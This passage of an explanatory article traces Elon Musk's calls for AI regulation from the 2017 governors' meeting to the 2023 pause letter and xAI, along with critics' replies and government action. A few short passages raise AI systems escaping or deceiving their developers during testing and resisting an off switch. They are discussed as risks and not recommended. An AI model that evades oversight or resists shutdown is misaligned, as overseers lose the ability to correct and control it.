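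He may have meant the two requests as stages, with the power to pause coming last. His words allow that reading, but it brings back the delay he had complained about. If an agency takes years to set up and then studies the field before writing any rules, companies could build a dangerous system in the meantime. A legislature could avoid this by giving the agency the power to demand information and to halt work in an emergency from its first day, but Musk did not propose that. He also seemed to assume he knew what the study would find: "Once there is awareness, people will be extremely afraid, as they should be." The study might instead have found that the danger was remote, and he did not say what should happen then.

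The press reported the stronger request. On the day of the session, Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, described a call for "swift and decisive government intervention." GeekWire's *Elon Musk at NGA meeting* reported that Musk asked for something like a "Federal Artificial Intelligence Administration," a name that does not appear in the transcript.

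Musk corrected this impression on August 2, during a call with Tesla investors. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) printed his comments in full. He said that any risk to the public "deserves at least insight from the government," and that insight "is different from oversight." He thought government should understand what was going on and then decide which rules were appropriate. He said he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI, and dismissed reports that he was as "straw man, hyperbole things." He added that AI had great benefits.

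Musk was right that he had never asked for a permanent stop, but "pause" and "slow down" were his own words, so the reporters had not invented much. His milder tone didn't last. On August 11 he wrote on Twitter that AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea," which was then testing long-range missiles. He also wrote that AI should be regulated like cars, planes, food and drugs, which would require governments to do much more than study it.

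### Whether regulated companies would move abroad

Answering Ducey, Musk predicted that most AI companies, though "not mine," would "squawk" that regulation would stifle innovation and push the work to China. He thought they were bluffing. "Has Boeing moved to China? Nope," he said, adding that carmakers had not moved either. He said that only "really overbearing" regulation would drive companies out, and that he was not proposing that.

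Boeing is a poor test of this, because the FAA decides whether an aircraft may carry passengers in the United States wherever it was built. Boeing could not escape American rules by moving, though it had just started work on a plant in Zhoushan, China, to paint 737s and fit their interiors in order to win Chinese customers. An AI rule that applied to every product sold in the United States would work the same way, and Musk's conclusion would probably hold. A rule about research would be easier to avoid, because a laboratory consists mostly of people and computers, and a company could train a model abroad and keep its American customers.

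Moving between states is easier still, and the governors could make only state rules. Musk had explained earlier in the session how Tesla chose Nevada for its battery factory. He said other states had offered slightly larger incentives, but Tesla chose Nevada because of how fast the factory could open, the risks and the cost of transport to California. Nevada's package was worth $1.3 billion, according to Rindels in *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future*. Tesla had therefore considered government policy when choosing between states, though policy did not decide the matter alone.

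A more serious version of the China objection is that American companies might stay and obey the rules while Chinese companies overtake them, and the Boeing example does not answer it. Five days after the Providence meeting, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Later that year, Caleb Watney of R Street, a libertarian think tank, warned of a "global arbitrage" effect, in which a ban in the United States or Europe pushes development to other powers, according to Nextgov's *Congress wants to set the stage for AI regs* (2017). The objection is weaker against giving regulators insight into AI, since a company loses little time answering an agency's questions. It is much stronger against a pause, and the obvious answer is an international agreement. Musk had mentioned international oversight at MIT, but he did not raise it with the governors.

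### Regulations that never die

People who favour acting early often argue that a needless rule, unlike an extinction, can be reversed. But Musk had told the governors near the start of the session that regulations are "immortal" and never die "unless somebody actually goes and kills them." He recommended going back to "scrub" them periodically.

His example was an early rule, which he said existed in many states, that someone with a lantern had to walk a hundred paces in front of every car. The best-known law of this kind, passed in Britain in 1865, required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of steam engines on the roads. This was an awkward example for someone about to ask for proactive regulation, because lawmakers wrote such rules out of fear of an unfamiliar machine, before they knew how it would behave. Ducey feared the same would happen with AI. A law can guard against this by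 expiring after a few years unless the legislature renews it. Such a law would have suited both of Musk's concerns well, but he did not suggest one when the conversation turned to AI.

Tesla was also trying to get rid of some regulations that weekend. Many states require carmakers to sell through independent dealers, and Tesla sells directly to drivers. AppleMagazine's *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (2017) reported that before giving his warning about AI, Musk asked some governors to lift such laws. Tesla requested a private meeting with John Bel Edwards of Louisiana, who had recently signed a law that the company said blocked its sales there. Musk met Gina Raimondo of Rhode Island and Dannel Malloy of Connecticut, whose representatives confirmed that direct sales came up, according to CBS News' article of the same title. Musk did not mention direct sales on stage.

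Musk could consistently oppose dealership laws and call for AI regulation, because dealership laws protect dealers from competition, while he wanted AI regulation to guard against disasters. He was less specific about AI than his company was about car sales, where it knew which governor to see and which law stood in its way. Although he considered AI the greatest risk facing civilization, he brought no draft bill, named no statute, and described a first step only when Hickenlooper and Ducey questioned him.

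Some people suspected that the warnings were good for Musk's business. KQED mentioned a Vanity Fair article by Maureen Dowd from earlier that year, in which critics argued that he cared less about saving the world than about "buffing his brand." The publicity may have helped him, but that doesn't affect whether his argument was sound.

### Zuckerberg, Brooks and Etzioni

Mark Zuckerberg responded on July 23, while answering questions from Facebook users in a live video. He said he was optimistic about AI and that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were "pretty irresponsible." He argued that AI would help doctors diagnose diseases and make cars safer, so anyone who wanted to slow it down was arguing against those things too. Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited."

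Zuckerberg was right that delay can do harm. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2017, and if AI can prevent many such deaths, a pause of several years would mean more people die. But a technology with large benefits can still carry a small chance of catastrophe. His argument also applies only to slowing AI down, and an agency that was gaining insight into AI would not have delayed safer cars. Musk could have pointed this out, as he more or less did ten days later, instead of questioning Zuckerberg's competence.

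Brooks had already questioned Musk's understanding of AI, and AIwire (2017) observed that he was accusing Musk of the same failing Musk saw in Zuckerberg. His best objection, which he made to TechCrunch, was that a regulation either "changes something in the world" or applies to nothing, in which case there is no reason to have it. He asked, "Tell me, what behavior do you want to change, Elon?" Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* reports that at MIT, two days after the Providence session, Brooks suggested regulating "the self-driving system on his Teslas" instead.

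Brooks's question was fair, and Musk had not answered it. The jab about Tesla also had substance. A driver in Florida had died in May 2016 while using Tesla's Autopilot, and NHTSA had investigated the crash and closed the case without finding a defect. But a government can regulate both cars and advanced AI, so the point about Tesla was no reason to leave AI unregulated.

In 2017 a company could train a powerful AI system without telling any official. A law could change that by requiring companies to report what their systems can do and any serious accidents. Such a law would alter companies' behaviour without anyone having to know beforehand which danger is real. Altman had suggested something similar in his 2015 blog post. Musk could have meant such a duty when he spoke of "insight", but he never spelled one out for the governors.

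Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, offered an alternative that September in his New York Times article *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Etzioni, 2017). He called Musk's view alarmist but accepted that AI raised valid concerns about weapons, jobs and privacy. He opposed slowing research because he thought countries such as China would then pull ahead. He argued that governments should regulate what AI does in the world, such as driving a car, and leave the fast-changing and ill-defined field of AI research alone. Under his three proposed rules, an AI system should obey every law that applies to its human operator, disclose that it is not human, and not keep or reveal confidential information without permission. He also wanted every system to have a reliable off switch.

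These rules are much more concrete than anything Musk proposed, and they would deal well with most of the harm that AI does to individuals. The first even covers Musk's share portfolio example, because the owner could not escape punishment by saying that the AI had started the war. But punishment comes after the act, and it deters only people who can foresee what their system will do. The portfolio's owner did not intend a war and had no reason to expect one.

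Musk and Etzioni's underlying disagreement was about when the danger begins. Etzioni assumed that a system becomes dangerous when someone uses it. If a very capable system could escape or deceive its developers during testing, rules about use would come too late, and a regulator would have to inspect laboratories. The off switch was Etzioni's one concession to this possibility. If Bostrom is right that a capable system would have a reason to stop people from using it, making the switch reliable is the hard part.

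### What the states did

Hickenlooper wanted to follow up. He told NPR that governors of both parties might work on solutions together, as they were then trying to do with health care. State laws on the gravest dangers of AI came years later. Colorado adopted a broad AI law in 2024, under Hickenlooper's successor, but it concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers of the most capable models to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. New York followed with its RAISE Act.

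Arizona had given an example of reactive regulation long before that. Ducey had welcomed companies that wanted to test self-driving cars, and in March 2018 one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days later, far faster than the years-long process Musk had described. Reacting this way may be acceptable for a danger that kills one person at a time, but Musk argued that AI might not allow a second attempt.

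The governors returned to the subject in autumn 2026. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland and chair of the National Governors Association (NGA), formed a bipartisan group on AI because he thought the federal government was not acting, according to ABC News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (2026). On November 22 the group published six principles to inform Congress and guide the states. "We agree that humans must stay in control," Moore said in the NGA's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026).

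*'Humans must stay in control'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the plan includes independent safety reviews of advanced models and would require developers to report serious security breaches and safety incidents. These are specific ways of gaining insight and would be a reasonable answer to Brooks. The governors also left national and international risks to the federal government, which is consistent with Musk's argument from the start.

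Ducey's objection also returned. A conservative news site headlined its story about the plan *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (Charles, 2026), and complained in the rest of the headline that they were demanding a say in regulating it anyway. Moore gave some evidence for this side when he told the Associated Press that parts of an AI order he had signed in 2024 were "antiquated now." Rules for AI can evidently go out of date in two years, so officials would have to keep gaining insight after the first rules were in place.

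### What Congress did

On December 12, 2017, three senators and two representatives introduced the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, the nearest thing in Congress to Musk's first step. The bill would have created a committee to advise the Secretary of Commerce. *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development* (2017), an announcement from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, quotes one sponsor, Representative John Delaney of Maryland, as saying it was "time to get proactive on artificial intelligence." Musk had also used the word "proactive," but Delaney was talking about economic disruption and expected the overall effect of AI to be positive. None of the sponsors mentioned Musk in the announcement, and there is no evidence that the bill came from his request.

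The U.S. Senate bill *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) proposed a committee of 19 voting members: six from industry, six from civil society, five from universities and research, and two from labour organizations. They would have studied investment, jobs, bias, privacy and the government's own use of AI, among other subjects. The subjects it listed did not include extinction or the loss of human control. The bill did ask for advice on artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a future system at least as capable as a person across a wide range of behaviour, as well as on narrower systems. The members could also add subjects of their own, so they could have studied Musk's concern.

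The committee could have held hearings and taken testimony, but it could not have made rules or forced a company to answer. This was partly deliberate, as R Street had advised the sponsors against a commission that could write its own rules, Nextgov reported. Watney thought so little was known about how AI would develop that any specific regulation was very unlikely to have its intended effect. He and Musk agreed that the government lacked knowledge, but Musk concluded that it needed an agency to gain that knowledge and then act, while Watney opposed giving an agency the power to act yet.

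The bill's timetable was slow for anyone who shared Musk's fears. The committee would have had 540 days to report, and the Secretary another 90 days to send recommendations to Congress. Even if the bill had become law the day it was introduced, the recommendations could have arrived as late as September 2019, more than two years after the Providence meeting.

The Senate version of the FUTURE Act never moved beyond its introduction, according to ProPublica's *S.2217*, and the House version also died. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii was planning a separate bill for an independent AI commission, according to EPIC's *Support for Bills Establishing Oversight of AI Grows in Congress* (2017), but Congress did not create one. The FUTURE Act's sponsors tried again in 2020. Congress set up a national AI advisory committee through a different law, which took effect in January 2021, and the committee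 first met in May 2022. It could give advice but could not compel a company to disclose anything.

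## Calls for an oversight body from 2018 to 2021

On March 11, 2018, Musk called for "a public body that has insight and then oversight" of AI while answering questions at South by Southwest (SXSW), a technology and arts festival in Austin, Texas. An audience member had again raised the subject, asking how Musk's view differed from that of other experts, according to MedCity News (2018). About a thousand people had come at twelve hours' notice, and Engadget's *Witnessing the Church of Elon Musk* (2018) described heads nodding in unison as he spoke.

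The new body's job would be "to confirm that everyone is developing AI safely." This was more specific than anything Musk had told the governors, because it gave the body a task and applied to every developer. The task implies at least outside testing. If the body could also stop a company that failed the tests, the arrangement would amount to licensing, but Musk didn't say what would happen to such a company.

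Musk remained skeptical of regulation in general. In the same session, he compared modern society to Gulliver, tied down by tiny strings, and proposed that laws on Mars should expire automatically unless people wanted to keep them.

Musk said experts who dismissed the danger disliked the idea that a machine could be smarter than they were. Even if that was true of some of them, it doesn't show they were wrong. His better evidence was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of chess, played against itself for four hours and then beat Stockfish, the best chess program, in a 100-game match. But he was again reasoning from a game, as he had with AlphaGo in 2017. Chess and Go have fixed rules and a clear winner, which most human work lacks.

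He also predicted, wrongly, that self-driving cars would handle essentially all driving by the end of 2019, at least twice as safely as a person. His sense of how fast AI was moving was unreliable even for a product his own company was building. Forecasts can also underestimate progress, though, and language models soon improved faster than many researchers had expected.

### Narrow AI, Steven Pinker and Facebook

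Musk told the Austin audience that narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task, was "not a species-level risk," though it would eliminate jobs and produce better weapons. Syrmopoulos quotes him in *Elon Musk Warns 'AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes'* as saying that digital superintelligence was the fundamental risk.

Two weeks earlier, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker had challenged Musk on this, saying on a WIRED podcast that if Musk were serious about the threat, "he'd stop building those self-driving cars." Pinker added that Musk evidently didn't expect his cars to race across pavements and mow people down. Musk replied on Twitter that even Pinker did not understand the difference between narrow and general AI. He wrote that general AI had a million times more computing power and "an open-ended utility function," roughly a goal not confined to one task.

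Morris (2018), in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker*, took Musk's side and called Pinker's remark "deeply silly." Musk's distinction between self-driving cars and general AI answers the remark, since a car's ability to stay in its lane is little evidence about a system that can make its own plans. But Musk wrote about general AI as if it already existed, when nobody had built one and nobody could know how much computing power it would need.

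Pinker made a better argument in *Enlightenment Now*, published that month. He thought a machine smart enough to outwit humanity would hardly misunderstand an instruction and wreck the world by mistake. However, a system can understand what people meant without aiming for it, just as a tax lawyer usually knows what the legislature intended and looks for a loophole anyway. Neither man addressed the hard question in the exchange, which is whether engineers can give a machine the intended goal.

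Facebook's AI staff were blunter. LeCun called Musk's demand for prompt regulation "nuts," according to The Next Web (2020). In May 2020 Jerome Pesenti, who ran the company's AI department, wrote on Twitter that Musk had "no idea what he is talking about," and Musk replied, "Facebook sucks." Pesenti also said that there was no such thing as artificial general intelligence and that AI was nowhere near matching humans.

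Pesenti's first point is mostly about terminology. An AI could be dangerous without being good at everything if it were better than people at enough things, such as hacking and persuasion. His second point was a common view in 2020, but ChatGPT appeared two and a half years later. Musk's reply didn't address either point.

The critics could have asked Musk where narrow AI ends. A chatbot that writes code, poems and legal letters falls somewhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. An agency that waited for a superintelligence before acting would have ignored all the systems that led up to it.

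### Whether AI can be controlled like nuclear warheads

Musk's best-known line in Austin was that "AI is far more dangerous than nukes." He said it would be insane to let anyone build nuclear warheads if they wanted, and asked why AI had no oversight.

Musk's claim that AI was "far more dangerous" than nuclear warheads was a forecast, because digital superintelligence did not exist in 2018. Two warheads had killed more than 100,000 people in 1945. Even if the forecast was correct, governments would still need a way to control AI. They can control warheads mainly because of three practical facts unrelated to how dangerous warheads are.

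| What makes control possible | Warheads | AI in 2018 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | No: graphics chips were on general sale and researchers published their methods | Partly: few factories can make the best chips, but they make millions |
| Visible sites | Enrichment plants, reactors and test explosions | No: a few chips in an office could train an important model | Yes for the largest training runs, no for copying a finished model |
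| Few builders | Nine states | No: companies, universities and hobbyists | Partly: a small number of companies lead, mostly American and Chinese |

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind needed for bombs, and concentrating it usually takes thousands of centrifuges. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting material to weapons, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors can therefore look for a specific substance in known buildings, though North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006.

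Inspectors would have had nothing similar to rely on for AI in 2018. That June, OpenAI published its first GPT language model, which it had trained for about a month on eight graphics chips. No satellite could have detected that, and a public body that had to check "everyone" could not have found every developer.

The comparison fits better now. The largest training runs need tens of thousands of specialized chips or more, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The United States has restricted exports of the best chips to China since 2022. A government that wanted to know who was training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, could count the chips.

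It would lose track of a model once training was over, because a finished model is a file that takes far fewer chips to run than to train. Unlike a stolen warhead, a stolen model can be copied onto as many computers as are available to run it. Better methods also reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, so chip counts would miss a growing number of capable systems.

AI is also harder to give up than nuclear weapons. *Our Last Innovation?* (Preliasco, 2018) quotes Allison Duettmann, an AI safety researcher who ran a workshop at the same festival, as saying that more intelligent systems give "a multiplying factor in every other domain," so anyone who sees a rival developing them has a reason to follow. South Africa dismantled its six warheads without harming its economy, but a country that gave up advanced AI might lose medicines, software and exports. Duettmann thought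 nobody could stop states and companies from building it, so the task was to make them do it responsibly. Her conclusion fits the public body Musk wanted better than Musk's own comparison with nuclear warheads does, because the rules on warheads forbid almost everyone from having them.

### The Rogan and Swisher interviews of 2018

Musk sounded resigned on Joe Rogan's podcast in September 2018. "This was futile," he said of his attempts to slow AI down and regulate it. "I tried for years." He said he worried less than before, mainly because he had become more fatalistic, and that AI was "definitely going to be outside of human control," which might turn out terrible or great. The Singju Post has the transcript.

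Musk said he had warned Obama, Congress and "a meeting of all 50 governors," though a little over 30 governors had attended. He thought they had not understood, had not believed the danger was near or had not known what to do. He suggested that a government committee first gain insight into AI and then perhaps propose some rules, the same order he had recommended to the governors. This amounted to a government study, the weakest form of regulation, although he had said six months earlier that AI was worse than nuclear weapons.

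The committee proposal was also slow, given that Musk told Rogan, "You can't take 10 years from the point at which it's dangerous." The committee's rules might have limited people's use of AI against each other, which he told Rogan was probably the main danger in the early stages. But it is hard to see what else they would achieve if AI was certain to escape human control.

When Rogan said he would rather have Musk handle AI than the government, Musk pointed out that he had no power to regulate other companies. His alternative was Neuralink, which aimed in the long term to connect brains to AI so closely that people would merge with it. "If you can't beat it, join it," he said. He may have been sincere, but his argument meant that if regulation failed, the case for one of his products became stronger.

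Few people discussed any of this, because Musk also smoked marijuana on camera. TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* remarked that his comments "got lost in the smoke." NASA, which was paying SpaceX to develop a spacecraft for its astronauts, ordered a safety review of the company's workplace culture that November, reportedly because the video had annoyed the agency's leaders.

In an interview with Kara Swisher published on November 2, Musk said the committee would spend "a year or two gaining insight" and then write rules "in consultation with industry." Swisher asked whether he saw that happening. "I do not," he said. Piper (2018) quoted the exchange in the Vox article *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence*.

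This was Musk's most complete description of a procedure so far. The procedure would begin with a study and end with binding rules, whose content he left to the committee. Consulting the industry risked regulatory capture. Musk told Swisher that AI power was concentrated at Google and DeepMind in particular, so the committee's best sources would have been the companies with the most to lose from regulation.

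The timetable looks reasonable in hindsight. A committee that began in early 2019 would have finished by early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT. It might have studied the wrong things, since few experts in 2019 expected chatbots to set off the AI race. But it could have left the government with staff who knew the companies and were used to questioning them.

Piper reported that Musk also claimed his recommendation had been consistent "for the longest time." The order of steps had stayed the same since 2017, but the powers he proposed had changed. He told the governors he wanted a regulator that could pause the whole industry, told the SXSW audience he wanted a body that checked everyone, and told Swisher he wanted a committee.

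### "Including Tesla"

On February 17, 2020, Musk wrote on Twitter that "All orgs developing advanced AI should be regulated, including Tesla." When asked whether national governments or a global organization such as the United Nations should regulate them, he answered, "Both." Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns that all A.I. must be regulated, even at Tesla* (2020) quotes both statements.

Musk was reacting to an article in MIT Technology Review by Karen Hao, who reported that competition and the need for money had eroded OpenAI's founding ideals. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board only two years before, commented that it "should be more open" and that he had very limited insight into it. If he could not tell what OpenAI was doing, officials had little chance of finding out without a legal right to the information.

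Musk's offer to put his own company under the rules is some evidence of sincerity, since a businessman who wanted only to burden his rivals would have left Tesla out. But the offer required little sacrifice, because no such rule was pending and NHTSA already oversaw Tesla's cars. In the tweet, Musk said who should be regulated but not how. The tweet is also hard to reconcile with his answer to Pinker, in which he used cars as the example of narrow AI. Either he counted some narrow systems as "advanced" AI, or he now thought Tesla's work went beyond narrow AI.

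### The FAA and the FDA as models

On his third appearance on Rogan's podcast, on February 11, 2021, Musk specified the kind of oversight body he wanted, "a regulatory agency like the FAA" or the FDA, and joked that "We need an acronym." Corporate Crime Reporter's *Elon Musk Talks Auto Safety and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* gives no date for the conversation but describes it as three and a half hours long. That length distinguishes it from his previous appearance, which Rev's *Joe Rogan Elon Musk Podcast Transcript May 7, 2020* (2020) puts at a little over two hours.

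Musk's comparison to the FAA and FDA amounted to a request for licensing, the strongest form of oversight he proposed in these years, because both agencies approve products before the public can use them. He said somebody had to tell Facebook, Google or Tesla "this is okay or it is not okay." He then offered a weaker alternative, "or at least report back to the public," which would amount to outside testing with disclosure if the agency did nothing more.

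Rogan doubted that a government agency could oversee AI. Musk replied that companies can capture a government agency, but are more likely to capture a body the industry runs itself. Without an outsider, he said, "the inmates are running the asylum." He compared government to a referee, who may be annoying but is better than no referee, though he said California had more referees than players. He later moved away from this position. In 2026 Fortune reported that he wanted rival laboratories to review each other's frontier models before release, with the government as a last resort.

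Musk's main historical example was the seat belt, which he said carmakers had fought for ten to twenty years while people died. The federal government required belts in new cars from 1968. The industry's longest fight was against airbags and other automatic restraints, and it lasted through the 1970s and into the 1980s. This fight supports his argument just as well, because carmakers again opposed a device that would save thousands of lives.

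A few minutes after asking for an agency to check what companies say about safety, Musk said that modern airbags were so good that people might no longer need seat belts, and that an unbelted child sitting badly in the front of a Tesla was "probably still fine." This contradicts NHTSA's advice that airbags work together with belts and that an inflating airbag can kill a child who is too close to it.

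### What governments did

The US government was already taking steps to study AI when Musk told Joe Rogan that nobody had listened. Three weeks earlier, in August 2018, President Donald Trump had signed a defence law that created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the 15-member commission, which included several people from large technology companies. It studied AI for about two years and published its final report in March 2021.

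This commission had a different purpose from the committee Musk described to Swisher, despite its similar form. The commissioners worried most about falling behind China and urged the government to spend far more on AI. They could not write rules, and they did not propose a general safety regulator. The FUTURE Act, which would have set up a broader advisory committee, was also still pending during both 2018 interviews, and there is no sign that Musk campaigned for it.

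Unlike Musk, the Trump White House favored limited regulation of AI. An executive order in February 2019 promoted AI research and told agencies to reduce barriers to using the technology. In November 2020 the president's budget office instructed them to avoid rules that would needlessly hold AI back. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered makers of automated-driving and driver-assistance systems, including Tesla, to report serious crashes. That order, though limited to cars, was the closest any US agency came in these years to the "insight" Musk wanted regulators to have.

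The European Union went furthest toward regulating AI. The European Commission published a policy paper on the subject on February 19, 2020, two days after Musk's tweet about Tesla, but the timing was a coincidence because officials had been preparing the paper for months. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which would ban a few uses of AI and require companies to meet safety and documentation standards for risky ones, such as hiring and policing. Like Etzioni's rules, it mainly regulated uses of AI, and the first draft had no special duties for makers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

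None of these measures can be traced to Musk. Their drafters gave other reasons, mainly competition with China, road safety and civil rights, and no official is known to have credited him with the idea for any of them. He may have made politicians more willing to listen to others who worried about AI, but that kind of influence is nearly impossible to measure. In September 2023, when senators invited him to discuss AI, Fortune (2023) still wrote that the technology industry had grown "mostly unchecked by government."

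## The 2023 pause letter and the founding of xAI

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and asking governments to step in if the laboratories did not stop quickly. He had registered his own AI company less than three weeks before the letter made the news.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause in "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4." OpenAI had released GPT-4, its best language model, on March 14, eight days before the letter's date. Laboratories could continue to sell existing systems and train ones weaker than GPT-4. During the pause, they would write shared safety protocols with independent experts, and outsiders would audit the protocols. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system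 following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt."

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for safety protocols that would ensure AI systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt." This is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and it is stricter than the FDA's test for drugs. Because there was no settled way to measure AI safety, the requirement, taken literally, could have extended the six-month pause to years.

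The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors." They wanted governments to "institute a moratorium" if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. The letter did not specify who would verify the pause, what law a government could use to impose a moratorium, or how quickly the laboratories had to act.

An inspector would also have struggled to apply the limit. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Developers find out how capable a model is only after training it. They can calculate training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, in advance, but OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, so a rival could not have known whether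 it was under the limit.

The lasting measures were more practical. The signatories asked for new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI, which would track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. They wanted auditing and certification, liability for harm that AI causes, and watermarks to help people tell real material from synthetic. They also asked for public money for safety research and for institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. Brooks had asked Musk in 2017 what behaviour he wanted to change, and this list was a much better answer than any Musk had given. It still doesn't specify how much power the new authorities would have. Certification, for example, could be a licence that every developer needs or a voluntary label.

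### Musk's part in it

Musk is listed fourth among the prominent signatories, as chief executive of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. He had donated to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2015, and Reuters described the Musk Foundation as a major donor. The institute was working on AI safety before he gave it money, so its position did not originate with his donations, though a large donor can still have influence.

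Musk told CNBC (2023) in May that his friend Tegmark, FLI's president, had wanted him to sign the letter. He said he "knew it would be futile" but signed so that he could say, "for the record," that he had recommended a pause.

Fortune (2023) reported that the letter had more than 1,100 signatures on March 29, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted 27,565 by May 5. Some of the early signatures were false. In its answers to critics, FLI (2023) said that the letter had leaked before its release, that people had maliciously added names, and that it had since checked everyone at the top of the list.

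### From the Nevada filing to the launch

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 9 | Date of the Nevada filing that registers xAI, then spelled X.AI |
| March 22 | Date on the pause letter |
| March 29 | The letter makes the news, with Musk among the signatories |
| April 11 | Business Insider reports that Musk has bought about 10,000 processors for an AI project at Twitter |
| April 13 | Musk records a television interview with Tucker Carlson of Fox News |
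| April 14 | The press discovers the Nevada filing |
| April 17 | Fox airs the interview, in which Musk asks for an AI agency and announces a chatbot |
| April 26 | Musk meets Senator Chuck Schumer |
| July 12 | Musk launches xAI |

The filing named Musk as sole director and authorized the sale of 100 million shares, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023) reported that the filing became public in mid-April, just over two weeks after the letter. People who read the letter in March therefore could not have known that one of its best-known signatories had a new AI company.

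The purchase of processors is harder to date, and Musk could have ordered them before or after he signed the letter. Data Center Dynamics put the cost in the tens of millions of dollars and said it was unclear whether Musk or Twitter had paid. Engadget reported in *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project* that the chips were for a large language model, the same kind of system as GPT-4, and that Twitter had hired two former DeepMind researchers more than a month before the report. At least some of the preparation therefore came before the letter.

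In the Carlson interview, Musk described an agency, modeled on the FAA, that "initially seeks insight into AI, then solicits opinion from industry," and then proposes rules (Newsio, 2023). He hoped the major companies would "grudgingly" accept the rules, PYMNTS reported. Musk again wanted regulators to learn about AI before overseeing it, which fit poorly with the letter. The letter called for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not pause, and they had not done so.

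Musk used the same interview to announce "TruthGPT," which he said "might be the best path to safety," according to Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*. His plans had therefore been hidden for only a few weeks, and he disclosed this one himself, although the press had found the filing before the interview aired.

Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, was starting work on AI legislation. Mollman reported that Musk had welcomed this on Twitter as "Good news!" The two men met for over an hour on April 26. According to The Hill's *Musk meets with Schumer on Capitol Hill* (2023), they had met only once before, about ten years earlier, when Schumer visited SpaceX. Schumer said they talked about AI and about Tesla's large plant in Buffalo, in his home state. The Washington Times (2023) quoted a post in which Musk wrote that he had met Schumer and "many members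 of Congress about artificial intelligence regulation." Neither man described a particular rule. Schumer invited Musk to a Senate forum that September.

Musk's request was milder still on the day he launched xAI. In a live discussion on Twitter, he suggested that policymakers spend a few years learning about AI before overseeing it, according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China*. He also thought an industry body like the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade group, would be useful, although in 2021 he had warned Rogan against letting the industry oversee itself.

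Musk also predicted digital superintelligence within five or six years. A few years of study, followed by consultation and rule-making, would have used up most of that time. His new interest in self-regulation is some evidence that he asked for less once he had a company to protect. The timetable is poor evidence of this, because he had already proposed a year or two of study in 2018, long before xAI.

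### The charge that Musk wanted to catch up

Critics questioned the signatories' motives early on. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Spinellis argued that the letter mainly targeted OpenAI and gave other companies, including some that employed signatories, time to improve their products. Two years later, OpenAI's lawyers claimed in a court filing that Musk had backed the moratorium "to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up," as quoted in The Digital Insider's *OpenAI counter-sues Elon Musk for attempts to 'take down' AI rival*. In the same filing, OpenAI (2025) alleged that he wanted the technological lead "not for humanity but for Elon Musk."

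As a reason to reject the letter, the charge needs four claims:

1. Musk was already building a competitor to OpenAI when he signed.
2. The pause would have held OpenAI back and left his company free to work.
3. He signed for that reason.
4. People should therefore have ignored the call for a pause.

Musk was almost certainly building a competitor. The Nevada filing came before the letter, and in July he said that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*).

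The pause would have helped Musk catch up with OpenAI, but probably not by much. A company with no model could have trained one for months without coming near GPT-4's capabilities, while OpenAI could not have trained a successor. But OpenAI could have kept selling and refining GPT-4, and Altman said that April that it was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Google and Anthropic were also much better placed than Musk to use the delay. A six-month pause starting on the letter's date would have ended in late September. xAI announced its first Grok model in November, and it was weaker than GPT-4 in the company's own tests.

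His reason for signing is harder to establish. OpenAI made the accusation as a competitor defending itself against his lawsuit, and it relied heavily on the timing. If Musk knew the call was futile, he cannot have counted on it for extra time. But he did not claim this until May, after the call had plainly failed. His remark also weakens the case for his sincerity, because he gave up nothing by signing a request he expected everyone to ignore.

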